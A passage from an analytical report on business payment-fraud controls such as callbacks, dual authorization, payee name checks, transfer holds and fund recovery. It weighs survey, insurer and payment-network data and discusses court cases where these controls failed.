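The hospital evidence suggests that a second approver needs separate information. An approver could phone the supplier on the stored number, ask for the account number and type it into the payment system without first seeing what the clerk entered. The software would then compare the two numbers, so nobody could complete the check by trusting a colleague. Without an independent check like this, adding approvers may achieve little, as when a three-person approval failed at the manufacturer Mississippi Silicon.

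The instruction to the approver should also be specific. In an experiment with medication checklists, an explicit instruction to check the patient's identity raised detection of identity errors by 65 percentage points. An instruction such as "Phone the stored number and have the supplier read out the account number" is therefore likely to work better than "Verify the change".

Employees also need to be free to refuse. The nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study could point to the danger of an overdose, but a clerk often can't prove that a payment is fraudulent. A written rule that applies to everyone, including the chief executive, lets the clerk refuse without accusing the caller of lying. Managers have to support employees who follow the rule, even when the delayed payment turns out to be genuine.

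Staff also need to be free to consult colleagues, and evidence from real practice in emergency medicine offers some support for this. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* summarizes a randomized trial in which pairs of emergency physicians cross-checked each other's work. Adverse events fell significantly, though mainly because there were fewer near misses. Criminals try to prevent such consultation by demanding secrecy, as in the instructions described in a 2026 US indictment. A company can tell its staff that no request is too confidential to discuss with a named person in finance or legal.

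It is risky to apply the percentages from nursing to company payments. Nurses' mistakes are mostly accidents, whereas a criminal studies the check and chooses a lie that is likely to pass it. A nurse doing a second check is usually checking a colleague, but an approver may be questioning someone who can fire them. On the other hand, most payments can wait until tomorrow, while a patient may need a medicine now, so refusing a request by delaying it often does less harm in a finance department.

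Fraud is also much rarer than the errors in these experiments. The nurses in the 2026 trial had 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses. A payment approver may release thousands of genuine payments without seeing one fraud, which makes it hard to keep checking carefully. A company can reduce this problem by doing the full independent check only for new accounts and changed bank details. This also limits the time spent on checks. In Sydney, each double-check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital. A company that changes the bank details of 20 suppliers a month and spends 15 minutes on each independent check would spend five hours a month.

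## Data from payment networks, insurers and company surveys

A single finance department may face a serious impersonation fraud only once in ten years, which is too rare to show whether its controls work. Payment networks and insurers handle thousands of real cases a year, but they did not collect their data to test controls, so most of the figures compare one year with another. The data is most useful for assessing payee name checks and the recovery of stolen money. It includes little about callbacks except companies' own statements that they make them.

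### How a payee name check works

Suppose the clerk in the $80,000 example types the parts supplier's name and the account number from the fraudulent letter into the bank's website. The clerk's bank sends both to the bank that holds the account, which compares the name with its own records and replies before the clerk authorizes the payment. The exchange runs in the background in real time, according to Strategy&'s *IBAN-name check*, so it hardly delays an honest payment. (An IBAN is an international bank account number.) If the account belongs to someone other than the supplier, the clerk learns that the names don't match and can stop the payment.

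A cloned voice can't change the result of the name check, because the receiving bank compares only the typed name with the name in its records. This is true even if the criminal has convinced the clerk, the approver and the finance director. To get past the check, the criminal has to control one of those names or persuade the clerk to ignore the result.

### Results in the Netherlands and Britain

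The most impressive figures come from the Netherlands, where SurePay has run a name check for banks and businesses since 2017. PYMNTS's *SurePay, SEPAmail.eu and StreamMind Target Cross-Border Payments Fraud* quotes SurePay's chief executive, David-Jan Janse, as saying that customers had seen reported scams fall by 81% and misdirected payments by 67%. Janse was announcing a new product, the figures have no comparison group, and Dutch banks may have improved other defenses over the same years. The fall in misdirected payments is easier to attribute to the check, since a payer who has mistyped an account number has good reason to heed a warning. Strategy& provides some support, reporting that one Dutch bank saw a significant fall in domestic invoice fraud after it introduced the check.

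British figures are harder to interpret. The major British banking groups had to offer name checks from June 2020. Financial IT's *Has Confirmation of Payee Reduced APP Fraud?* (2022) reports losses from authorized push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick the victim into sending the money. These losses rose by 40% to more than £580 million in 2021, the first full year of the checks, which implies about £414 million in 2020. *Thought piece from Kate Fitzgerald* puts losses at £213 million in the first half of 2024, or about £426 million at an annual rate. If the two sources count losses in the same way, that is roughly the 2020 level.

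Neither the rise in losses in 2021 nor the later fall isolates the effect of the name check. Losses might have risen faster without it, and other measures may explain the fall. The totals also include scams against individuals, many of which don't involve a false name. For example, someone who pays for a nonexistent car will get a match if the seller gives his real name.

Britain's Payment Systems Regulator says in *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* that the check has helped to prevent fraud and covers over 99% of firms that use Faster Payments, the country's instant payment network. The coverage figure does not measure how much the check has reduced fraud.

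The most careful British study, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), examined the rule that payment firms must reimburse many scam victims. Frontier Economics estimated that the rule cut losses by £73 million a year and prevented nearly 35,000 scams, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. The study appears not to have evaluated name checks or the law on delayed payments. A simple comparison of losses in recent years could therefore credit name checks with reductions caused by the reimbursement rule.

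Data from the European Union should eventually provide better evidence. Banks there have had to offer the check since October 2025, and most member states had years of fraud without it, so fraud before and after the change can be compared. More than a year later, no European regulator appears to have published results.

### What gets past a name check

A match shows that the account belongs to the person or company whose name the clerk typed, but not that the clerk's employer owes them money. A criminal can register a company with a name close or identical to the supplier's and open an account for it. It may be easier to tell the clerk that the supplier now collects payment through another firm, and give the real name on the criminal's account. The clerk then types that name and gets a match.

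Many legitimate payments produce a mismatch, so payers learn to ignore the warnings. Suppose 5% of genuine new suppliers fail the check because they trade under another name, and one new supplier in 1,000 is a fraud that the check catches. Only about one warning in 51 would then be real. A clerk who has dismissed fifty mismatches will probably dismiss the next one too, especially after a call from the boss. A company can avoid relying on the clerk's judgement by requiring a callback whenever the check returns anything other than a full match.

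Criminals also move to payments that the check doesn't cover. At the Dutch bank where domestic invoice fraud fell, fraud moved to cross-border payments. Nasdaq Verafin's *A year of liability* describes a similar shift in Britain, towards smaller institutions and foreign accounts, though the company sells shared fraud data as the remedy.

Such a shift can make a domestic figure look much better than the overall result. If a country had 100 domestic and 20 cross-border frauds, and the check changed these to 40 and 60, domestic fraud would fall by 60% but total fraud by only 17%. A company whose suppliers are all in one country might see most of that 60% reduction, but a manufacturer that buys parts abroad could be worse off than before and needs callbacks for the payments the check doesn't cover.

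### Holds, limits and the new American rules

A hold delays a payment so that somebody has time to discover the fraud, but it achieves little if nobody uses the time. If a criminal poses as a parts supplier to divert an $80,000 payment, the real supplier doesn't know where the money is going, so it won't object during a two-day hold, only a month later when its invoice is overdue. A hold helps more against a fake executive who demands secrecy and speed, because the employee may calm down or the real executive may return from a flight. It is most useful when the company won't release the money until it has verified the request by callback.

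A limit on transfers can make a very large theft much harder. One policyholder of the cyber insurer At-Bay, with annual revenue between $25 million and $100 million, lost $9.65 million in 2025. If that company had capped transfers to new accounts at $250,000, the criminals would have needed 39 transfers, and someone would surely have questioned them before the last one. The cap has to be enforced in the bank's system, not just written in a policy document, and executives must not be able to raise it by telephone.

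In 2026, Nacha introduced fraud-monitoring rules for the US automated clearing house (ACH) network, which moves payroll, supplier payments and other transfers between bank accounts. The rules require both the sending and receiving sides of a payment to look for fraud, including business email compromise (BEC), according to a summary in the annual fraud survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026), a body for corporate treasury staff. Sending banks, large business senders and large receiving banks had to comply from March 20, and the rest from June 22.

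The duty on receiving banks may be the more useful one, since a receiving bank can see that an account is three days old and has just taken in $80,000. The rules cover ACH payments but not wires. In the AFP survey, 49% of organizations reported that BEC attacks had used wire transfers, compared with 31% for ACH credits, in which the payer sends the money. It is too early to know whether the rules reduce fraud or shift more of it to wires.

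### Getting the money back

When prevention fails, the victim's bank and the police can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. The FBI handled 3,900 such cases in 2025. Criminals had tried to take $1.16 billion in these cases, and the FBI helped to freeze 58% of it, or $679 million. The share was 61% for transfers within the United States, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. Subtracting the domestic cases leaves 326 international ones, in which about 52% of the money was frozen.

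A typical victim should expect less than 58%. The FBI received more than six BEC complaints that year for every freeze attempt, and some of those attempts concerned other crimes, such as fake technical support. Even if every frozen dollar had belonged to a BEC victim, the total would be only 22% of reported BEC losses. The FBI can also usually act when a victim reports quickly and knows where the money went, so its freeze attempts probably include the more hopeful cases.

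Victims don't always get frozen money back. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, works with foreign authorities to recover money sent abroad. Since 2015, its program has stopped $1.8 billion and returned just over $1 billion (FinCEN, 2026). Some of the difference may still be on its way to victims.

FinCEN has the best chance of recovering a transfer when victims report it within 72 hours. The table, based on claims data in At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), shows how that chance declines as victims take longer to report. It gives the share of fraud victims in 2024 and 2025 who got at least some money back.

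| Time before the victim told At-Bay | Recovered some money |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 days | 70% |
| 4 to 14 days | 53% |
| 15 to 30 days | 28% |
| More than 30 days | 27% |

Speed probably explains most of this pattern, since criminals move stolen money on as fast as they can. The kind of fraud may also explain part of it. A bank that notices a suspicious transfer may alert the victim early and hold the money, in which case the quick report didn't cause the recovery. Recovering "some" money can also mean recovering very little. In 2025, At-Bay put its overall recovery rate at 42% and the chance of a full recovery at one in five.

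Other sources give less encouraging figures for recovering money. The insurer Coalition recovered money in 32% of its transfer-fraud cases in 2025 (Help Net Security, *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft*, 2026), up from about a quarter a year earlier (Insurance Journal, 2025). In the AFP survey, 30% of organizations that had experienced payments fraud recovered more than three quarters of what they lost, and 20% recovered nothing.

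Companies often discover supplier fraud only when the real supplier asks for its money, which may be after the 72-hour window has closed. A company could phone the supplier on the stored number the day after the first payment to a new account and ask whether the money arrived. This is a poor substitute for calling before payment, but it would catch some of the frauds missed because staff skipped that call, while the chance of recovering the money is still good.

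### What insurers' claims show

Insurers investigate the losses they pay for, so they often know more about a fraud than the police do. At-Bay's report also promotes the company's email security and fraud detection, and Coalition presents its recoveries as a reason to buy its insurance, so neither has much reason to understate the threat. But both lose money when policyholders fall for a fraud, which gives them an interest in knowing what prevents it.

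Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* covers more than 100,000 policyholders in 2025. Coalition separates business email compromise claims from funds transfer fraud, in which money leaves the account. Criminals deceived someone in 71% of the transfer frauds, and 52% began with a compromised email account. In another 20%, criminals sent false instructions straight to the bank instead of tricking an employee into paying. These cases cost $218,000 on average, compared with $127,000 when an employee was tricked.

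When the accounts department never sees a payment, its callbacks cannot stop it, so the bank has to verify the instruction. Hurley (2026) lists callbacks to the customer and codes on a mobile device among the usual methods. Dual authorization should also work better here than it does against a deceived clerk, because a criminal with one employee's stolen password still needs a second person's approval, and that person may notice a payment that no colleague remembers entering.

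*5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (Coalition, 2026) draws too strong a conclusion from its finding that 39% of transfer frauds involved no confirmed email compromise. It takes this as a sign that criminals are attacking financial systems directly instead of manipulating employees, but only 20% of transfer frauds involved direct instructions to banks. At least 19% therefore involved neither a confirmed email compromise nor a direct instruction. These could include frauds that used a lookalike email address or a telephone call, both of which work by deceiving employees.

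Coalition (2026) reports a rise early in the year in calls and messages from criminals who pose as the company's bank, ask for login details and then make the transfer themselves. The defense, as with a false supplier, is to hang up and call the bank on a known number.

If AI were making impersonation much more effective, one might expect transfer fraud to grow at every insurer. It has not.

| Insurer | Period | Transfer fraud as a share of claims | Change in number | Change in cost |
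|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | 2025 | 27% | Frequency down 18% | Average loss down 14%, to $141,000 |
| At-Bay | 2025 | About 30% | Frequency up about 1% | Average theft up 16%, to $285,000 |

The two insurers measure cost differently, and At-Bay's category of "financial fraud" may be broader, so their cost figures are hard to compare. The trends they report still conflict. At-Bay attributes the growth in fraud to generative AI, but its data don't separate frauds that used AI from frauds that didn't.

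A third insurer, Resilience, covers larger companies, with average revenue of about $2 billion. Its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) shows that transfer fraud's share of insured losses rose from 2.9% in the first half of 2024 to 9.2% in the first half of 2026. Resilience's head of risk operations, Judson Dressler, told CFO Dive (2026) that criminals were using voice cloning and other convincing impersonation to steal larger sums from fewer victims, though he called this evidence anecdotal.

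A share of losses can triple because other losses shrank, and that is what happened here. The same report gives enough detail for a rough calculation:

losses per 100 policies = claims per 100 policies × share of claims with a loss × average loss.

| | First half of 2024 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per 100 policies | 49.6 | 45.9 |
| Share of claims with a loss | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| Average loss | $846,000 | $470,000 |
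| All losses per 100 policies | $2.64 million | $733,000 |
| Transfer fraud's share of losses | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| Transfer fraud losses per 100 policies | $77,000 | $67,000 |

Transfer fraud cost Resilience's customers about as much per policy in 2026 as in 2024, or slightly less, though the 2026 figure could rise if recent claims become more expensive. Its share of losses tripled because the share caused by incidents at outside vendors fell from 81.5% in early 2024 to 2.3% two years later. The increase is therefore not evidence that voice cloning has made transfer fraud more costly.

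Resilience describes one loss that began with cloned voices on an audio-only Teams call. Its staff later recovered the money. Resilience concludes that a callback to the real chief executive on a known number would have exposed the fraud, which is very likely true because nobody had deceived the real chief executive.

None of these insurers reports how many victims had made a callback. To show whether callbacks prevent fraud, an insurer would have to publish both the share of defrauded customers who had made no callback and the share of all its customers who never make them. If both figures were 60%, the control would seem to be useless.

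Insurers already ask applicants about their verification procedures, so they may be able to compare, at least roughly, fraud rates at companies that always call back and companies that don't. For example, if 20 of 800 insured companies that always call back suffered a fraud, and 30 of 200 that don't, the rates would be 2.5% and 15%, a sixfold difference. Some of that gap would reflect other differences, because a company that is strict about callbacks is probably strict about much else, but the comparison would still be better evidence than anything now available.

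### Insurance that depends on a callback

DeField, Weeks and Moore (2026) explain in *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* that some insurance policies require employees to confirm changed bank details through a separate call or email. A company that skips this step may lose its cover. A company can also lose cover if it says in its application it follows a procedure that its staff ignore, and some of these disputes end in court.

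A separate email may satisfy the policy's condition, but a criminal who controls the supplier's mailbox will answer it. A company should therefore treat the condition as a minimum and phone the supplier anyway. The condition also gives a nervous clerk a good excuse, because "Our insurer won't cover this unless I call you back" is easier to tell a chief executive than "I'm not sure it's you."

Even a company that follows every condition may recover little. DeField and colleagues write that policies often cap cover for this kind of fraud at $250,000 or less, which is below the average theft in At-Bay's claims. Some cyber policies also have a retention (the loss the company must bear first) that is larger than the cap. In their example, a company with $100,000 of cover for fraudulent transfers must first absorb $1 million in covered losses. Companies that make large transfers can buy additional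 crime insurance.

The insurer Coalition reduces the retention for policyholders who report a transfer fraud within 72 hours. This gives managers another reason to report promptly, even when the employee involved is embarrassed.

### What companies say they do

In January 2026, AFP surveyed treasurers, cash managers and similar staff among its members and prospective members about 2025, and received 465 replies. About 59% came from organizations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, so the results describe large companies better than small ones. Truist, a bank that sells fraud protection, sponsored the survey, but AFP takes sole responsibility for the questions and conclusions.

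Respondents said which measures against BEC their organizations had adopted and how well they thought each one worked.

| Measure | Have adopted it | Adopters who call it very effective |
|---|---|---|
| Policies to verify changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96% | 58% |
| Training staff to identify fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |
| Calling the payee on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
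| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
| Ban on starting payments from emails or similar messages | 91% | 53% |
| Passcode known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% |

Treasury staff rate callbacks above every other control on the list, and well above training. This agrees with the reasoning about what each control depends on, but it is the opinion of people who chose the controls. The callback item is well worded because it specifies an official number and rules out one taken from an email. The table has no item specifically for dual authorization. The closest is senior sign-off, but a company can require two people to approve every payment without involving a senior manager. A senior manager may also approve a payment without checking anything.

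Nearly all large companies report making callbacks, yet this fraud still costs billions. The likeliest explanation is that the 94% figure describes policies rather than what clerks do. Similarly, nurses at the Sydney hospital double-checked more often than they followed the written procedure for double-checking. No comparable observation of accounts departments seems to exist.

Two companies that responded to the AFP survey had a verification control, but staff applied it incorrectly or too late. At one company, accounts staff phoned to confirm a customer's new bank details but used the number in the fraudulent email. The company avoided a loss only because a system error kept the old details in place and the criminal's account later rejected a wire. At the other company, a criminal had taken over an important supplier's mailbox. The false invoices passed all the normal approval steps, and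 somebody entered the new account details before the treasury department could confirm them.

Many organizations still lost money. Among those with revenue under $1 billion, 67% experienced attempted or actual payments fraud, and 48% of those lost money, or about 32% of the whole group. Among larger organizations, 81% experienced it and 66% of those lost money, or about 53% of the group. These losses include every type of payments fraud, so they don't measure how often callbacks fail. Checks were the most common target, and calling a supplier doesn't protect against checks stolen from the mail.

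Of the organizations in the AFP survey that experienced payments fraud, 7% reported a deepfake attempt, compared with 70% that reported BEC or other fraudulent email. The 7% is not directly comparable to the 0.5% of BEC complaints to the FBI that mention AI, because the survey counts organizations rather than complaints. A company that received one fake call and 200 fake emails during the year counts once in each AFP category. The survey also includes failed attempts, which companies seldom report to the FBI. Some respondents may have mistaken a human mimic for a voice clone, and others may not have recognized a convincing clone.

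The wording of a survey question can produce much larger numbers. DeField and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 73% of respondents had experienced cyber-enabled fraud in 2025 or knew someone who had. A person with a few hundred acquaintances will nearly always know a victim, so the figure is a poor measure of how often companies lose money.

Surveys can even make good controls look harmful. Suppose two companies each receive ten false requests to change bank details. The first calls back on every change and discovers all ten frauds. At the second, clerks delete eight odd-looking emails without telling anyone, but act on the other two and pay the criminals. The first company reports ten attacks and the second reports two, although only the second has lost money. Large companies add to the effect because they attract more criminals and can afford more controls. Some companies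 adopt a control only after a fraud, so both appear in the same year's answers.

Counting attacks is a poor way to judge a control, and counting the companies that have adopted it is not much better. A more useful survey would record how many changes to bank details each company processed last year, how many of those changes had a logged callback, and how many of the resulting payments went to a criminal.

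## Court and regulatory records of controls that failed

Court rulings and regulators' reports describe what employees did before a particular payment, sometimes based on sworn testimony, whereas surveys record the controls that companies say they have. The frauds below involved email or ordinary phone calls, so they show how controls fail when fraudsters don't use AI.

### Nine listed companies

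In October 2018, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, reported on nine companies that had paid criminals because of false emails. They lost about $100 million in total, according to Covington's *SEC Report Calls for Better Internal Accounting Controls for Cyber-Related Threats* (2018). Each lost at least $1 million, and two lost more than $30 million each, according to Debevoise's *SEC Investigation Report* (2018). The other seven therefore lost less than $6 million each on average.

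Some of the criminals posed as executives of the company and others as its suppliers. Some of the frauds lasted months and, according to JD Supra, came to light only when the police or another outside party stepped in.

At one company, an accounting employee misread the authorization rules and approved payments that only the chief financial officer could approve. Payment software that enforced the approval limits would have stopped this mistake. Employees at other companies often did not question the supposed deals, even when the deals had nothing to do with their jobs. This is harder to fix with software, because employees have to feel free to ask an executive why the money is needed.

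Skadden's *SEC Investigative Report on Cybersecurity Emphasizes Internal Controls* (2018) explains that the SEC was investigating whether the companies had broken a law that requires adequate internal accounting controls. The SEC took no enforcement action. It told companies to treat training as a critical part of their controls, according to NYU's *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*. The phishing trials give little reason to expect much from teaching staff to spot fakes, but training could plausibly teach employees their own approval limits.

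Court cases give more detail about individual payments. In the cases below, the company had no suitable control, staff skipped it, staff used the impostor's contact details to carry it out, or staff carried it out properly and it still missed the fraud.

### Companies without the control

Studco Building Systems, a metal fabricator in New York State, had bought steel from Olympic Steel for over nine years. In October 2018, it received an email saying that Olympic had changed banks. Studco verified nothing and sent four payments totalling $558,868.71 to the new account, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025). (The "circuits" are US federal appeals courts.)

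The fake was crude. The email came from Olysteel.net instead of Olysteel.com and had commas where full stops should be. Olympic was based in northern Ohio, but the new account was at a local credit union in Newport News, Virginia. The messages also gave phone numbers in two different states for the same manager. Calling either number would presumably have reached the criminals, but after nine years of dealing with Olympic, Studco must have had a real one. The ruling doesn't mention a company rule requiring a callback, so Studco probably didn't have one, though it's possible that an employee skipped a required call.

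The fraud against Don Hinds Ford, an Indiana car dealer, was much harder to notice. Don Hinds had agreed by email to buy twenty Ford Explorers from another dealer, Beau Townsend Ford, and planned to pay by check as usual. The Sixth Circuit's *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018) describes how a hacker inside the seller's mailbox changed the arrangement. The hacker set up rules that sent Don Hinds's messages to the deleted items folder and copied them to a Gmail account, and from there passed on only the messages that wouldn't reveal the fraud.

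Posing as the seller, the hacker then asked for a wire transfer for "tax related" reasons to a Texas account in the name of K.B. Key Logistics. Don Hinds sent $736,225 in three installments. Its office manager emailed a confirmation each time, but the hacker was answering the emails and replied that the money had arrived. Nobody at Don Hinds appears to have phoned the seller about the change of payment method, although the two salesmen knew each other.

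Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that holds money for property buyers, turned down dual authorization, which would probably have prevented the fraud. Its bank, BancorpSouth, had offered the control under the name "dual control", and Choice signed a waiver declining it. Choice also declined a daily limit on transfers.

In November 2009, Choice forwarded the bank a warning about criminals who steal passwords and wire money abroad, and asked whether the bank could restrict foreign transfers. The bank replied that it couldn't block only those and again recommended dual control. Choice refused because one employee was often alone in the office. Four months later, thieves used a virus to steal an employee's login and sent $440,000 to Cyprus.

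In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit rejected the argument that staffing made two-person approval impractical. The employee who was often alone in the office wasn't authorized to send payments. The two authorized employees both worked full time, and one could have entered a payment in the morning for the other to approve in the afternoon.

The thieves impersonated Choice to its bank and didn't have to trick anyone into making the payment. Dual authorization works best against this kind of theft.

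### An identity check that staff allegedly skipped

Clorox, the American household products maker, employed the IT firm Cognizant to run its help desk from 2013 to 2023. Before resetting a password, Cognizant's staff had to confirm the caller's identity through a Clorox system called MyID, and afterwards they had to notify the relevant people, according to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* in Today's General Counsel. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a criminal posing as an employee phoned twice in one day and obtained access without passing any check.

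Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes one of the partial transcripts in the lawsuit, in which the caller says they can't connect because they have no password, and the agent offers to provide it. Clorox alleges in the complaint, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), that the criminal used no elaborate trick and that there were "no authentication questions asked."

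Cognizant rejects the accusation and says Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably. Clorox sued for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. In March 2026, a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the $380 million suit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). That decision doesn't establish that Clorox's account is true.

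If it is true, a better identity check would have made no difference, because the agents didn't use the one they had. Skipping checks would also undermine app approval, which depends on the help desk registering the right phone.

### A callback to the criminals

The oil company Apache made a callback. In March 2013, a woman claiming to represent Petrofac, one of its suppliers, phoned an Apache employee in Scotland and asked for a change of bank details. The employee refused without a formal request on Petrofac letterhead. A week later, the accounts department received an email with a signed letter attached. The email came from petrofacltd.com, but Petrofac's real domain was petrofac.com.

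An Apache employee then phoned the number on the letterhead and concluded that the request was genuine. A different employee approved the change. Apache paid the criminals about £4.3 million. Within a month, it learned that Petrofac had received nothing. Apache recovered much of the money but still claimed a loss of about £1.5 million, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016).

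Apache had demanded a written request on letterhead, made a phone call and obtained a second approval. All three controls relied on the same forged letter, and the demand for letterhead gave the criminals an opportunity to supply the phone number. The judges had no doubt that a properly directed call would have prevented the change, and suggested using the contact details Apache already had from past dealings.

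### Approvals completed as written

At Mississippi Silicon, a metal manufacturer, three people followed the company's procedure for large transfers and sent about $1.025 million to criminals. In October 2017, the chief financial officer received an email that appeared to come from Energoprom, a regular supplier, and gave new bank details. The email included genuine earlier messages about invoices and shipments, and a signed letter on the supplier's letterhead.

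The Fifth Circuit's *Mississippi Silicon Holdings, L.L.C. v. Axis Insurance Company* (2021) lists the three steps:

1. The chief financial officer entered the transfer on the bank's website.
2. Another employee confirmed it there.
3. The chief operating officer authorized it in a phone call with the bank.

None of these steps required anyone to ask Energoprom about the new account. The phone call could confirm only that Mississippi Silicon wanted to make the payment, which was true. Mississippi Silicon discovered the fraud in December, when Energoprom called about unpaid invoices.

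The Eighth Circuit judges in the Choice Escrow case thought it quite unlikely that two employees at one company would fall for the same scam. That assumption is reasonable when a thief has to infect two computers separately, but poor when a finance chief has already accepted a forged letter and the other employees are confirming that decision. At Mississippi Silicon, the second and third approvals seem to have added almost no independent information.

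A similar two-person check failed at Star Title, a Florida company that handles payments in house sales. The Eleventh Circuit's *Star Title Partners of Palm Harbor v. Illinois Union Insurance Company* (2022) describes the check in unusual detail but doesn't state the sum.

An employee, Dee Osborne, needed to pay off the seller's mortgage. She phoned the lender on a number provided by the seller, and a representative told her to email her request. A criminal replied with payment instructions, and a matching fax arrived too. Osborne checked that the reply had the right names, property address and loan number, and that the amount agreed with what the seller had told her. But her own email had contained the names, address and loan number, so anyone who read it could repeat them.

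Her colleague Kathy Wellington then compared the paper instructions with what Osborne had entered in the computer. They matched, and she released the money. This comparison is a good way to catch typing errors, but it won't catch a false account number that was copied correctly.

Star Title had no rule requiring anyone to call the lender about the instructions. Osborne said she would have taken further steps if she had noticed anything suspicious. The company later investigated and concluded that it could not have done anything better. That conclusion is hard to accept, because one more call to the lender would very likely have exposed the fraud.

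### Who bears the loss

The table sorts the failures and gives the result of each case. Star Title appears only once, although it involved both a completed approval and a missing callback.

| Company | Amount | Failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studco | $558,869 | No check of the new account | Receiving credit union not liable |
| Don Hinds Ford | $736,225 | No check outside email | Trial ordered to divide the loss |
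| Choice Escrow | $440,000 | Dual authorization declined | Bank not liable |
| Clorox (alleged) | $380 million claimed | Identity check skipped | Most claims continuing in March 2026 |
| Apache | £4.3 million paid | Callback used the impostor's number | No payment under computer-fraud cover |
| Mississippi Silicon | $1.026 million | Three approvals completed | Insurance paid $100,000 |
| Star Title | Not stated | Two-person check completed, no callback required | No insurance payment |

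Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank normally bears the loss from a thief's payment order unless the agreed security procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith. If the customer refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to use another, the court can count the refused procedure in the bank's favor. Choice Escrow therefore bore its $440,000 loss, and the Eighth Circuit also revived the bank's claim for legal fees.

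Studco sued the credit union that received its money. The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, a customer whom the criminals had fooled with a fake job. The credit union's software detected that her name didn't match "Olympic Steel Inc" and generated a warning for each payment. It also produced hundreds to thousands of other warnings every day, some over a missing initial. The software didn't alert anyone, and staff didn't routinely read the warning reports.

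The trial judge ordered the credit union to repay everything because reasonable routines would have revealed the mismatch. The Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that a receiving bank may rely on the account number alone unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people, and that it has no duty to find out. The judges thought that reviewing every trivial discrepancy would slow the payment system. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025).

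One of the three appeal judges, James Wynn, was less sure that the credit union knew nothing. The credit union had begun investigating Taylor's account in October, after two attempted overseas transfers triggered an alert, and it accepted more than $150,000 from Studco in November. Wynn still ruled against Studco because he thought the company could seek a refund only from its own bank.

The rule makes sense for keeping payments fast, but it gives receiving banks a weak incentive to read their warnings, because doing so may give them the knowledge that makes them liable. A payee name check avoids part of this problem by warning the payer instead. Studco knew whom it meant to pay, so it could have acted on one warning about Lesa Taylor far more easily than the credit union could review thousands.

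Buyers and sellers can also sue each other. The seller, Beau Townsend Ford, delivered twenty cars without being paid, and the trial judge ordered the buyer, Don Hinds, to pay again. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back for a trial on which company had been in the better position to prevent the fraud. The seller had let a hacker into its email account, and the buyer had followed odd instructions without verifying them.

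The same ruling describes two earlier cases in which judges applied this idea and reached opposite results. In one, a truck buyer had to bear a $570,000 loss because it should have confirmed a sudden change in the payment instructions. In the other, Amangoua Bile was due a $63,000 settlement. His lawyer received an email requesting payment to a London account. The lawyer phoned Bile and learned that the email was false, but didn't warn the firm that was about to pay. Two days later, the two sides' lawyers agreed by phone on a check. The paying firm then received an email from Bile's lawyer's real address asking for a wire to London instead, and sent the wire.

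The judge held that the paying firm had used ordinary care and did not have to pay again. Ordinary care may be a fair standard between the parties, but it is a low one for a payment control. The firm had agreed orally to send a check, then followed an email that overrode the agreement the same day.

Insurance may not cover the full loss. Mississippi Silicon's policy covered up to $1 million for "computer transfer fraud" but only $100,000 when an employee acted on a false instruction in good faith. The Fifth Circuit held that the $1 million limit applied only to transfers made without the company's knowledge or consent, and three employees had authorized these transfers. When staff follow an approval procedure, it is harder for the company to argue that it didn't know about the payment.

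Apache lost because the judges considered the email incidental to a payment that the company had authorized. Star Title lost because its policy covered impersonation of an employee, customer, client or vendor, and the impersonated mortgage lender was none of these. The policy also required Star Title to verify the request under its own procedures. The trial judge found that it had not tried to, but the Eleventh Circuit did not rule on that point.

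Other courts, applying other policies, have ruled for the policyholder. An American manufacturer that paid an impostor instead of its Chinese supplier won its claim under its computer-fraud insurance in 2018, according to *Sixth Circuit Finds Insurer Obligated to Cover Loss from Fraudulent Email Scheme*. The result can depend on a few words of the policy and on which state's law applies.

A cloned voice would probably change little in several of these disputes. Mississippi Silicon's $100,000 insurance cover already included false instructions by telephone, and Article 4A lets a receiving bank rely on the account number no matter how the criminals deceived the payer. A cloned voice could matter more when a court asks whether a buyer took ordinary care. A buyer who heard what seemed to be the seller's familiar voice has a better excuse than one who trusted a badly written email, but not a complete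 excuse if the buyer had the seller's real number on file and could have called it.

### Why successful checks rarely reach court

Cases about lost payments can prove that a control sometimes fails, but counting them can't give its failure rate, because a company that stops a fraud with a callback has no lost payment to sue over. If properly directed callbacks stopped 990 of every 1,000 frauds, only the other ten could produce such a case.

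These records don't even represent losses well. Insurance disputes are common in them partly because a victim with a large loss and an ambiguous policy has a reason to litigate. If the insurer pays promptly, or the loss is too small to justify a lawyer, there may be no ruling. The SEC's nine companies were also a selected group, since each had already lost at least $1 million.

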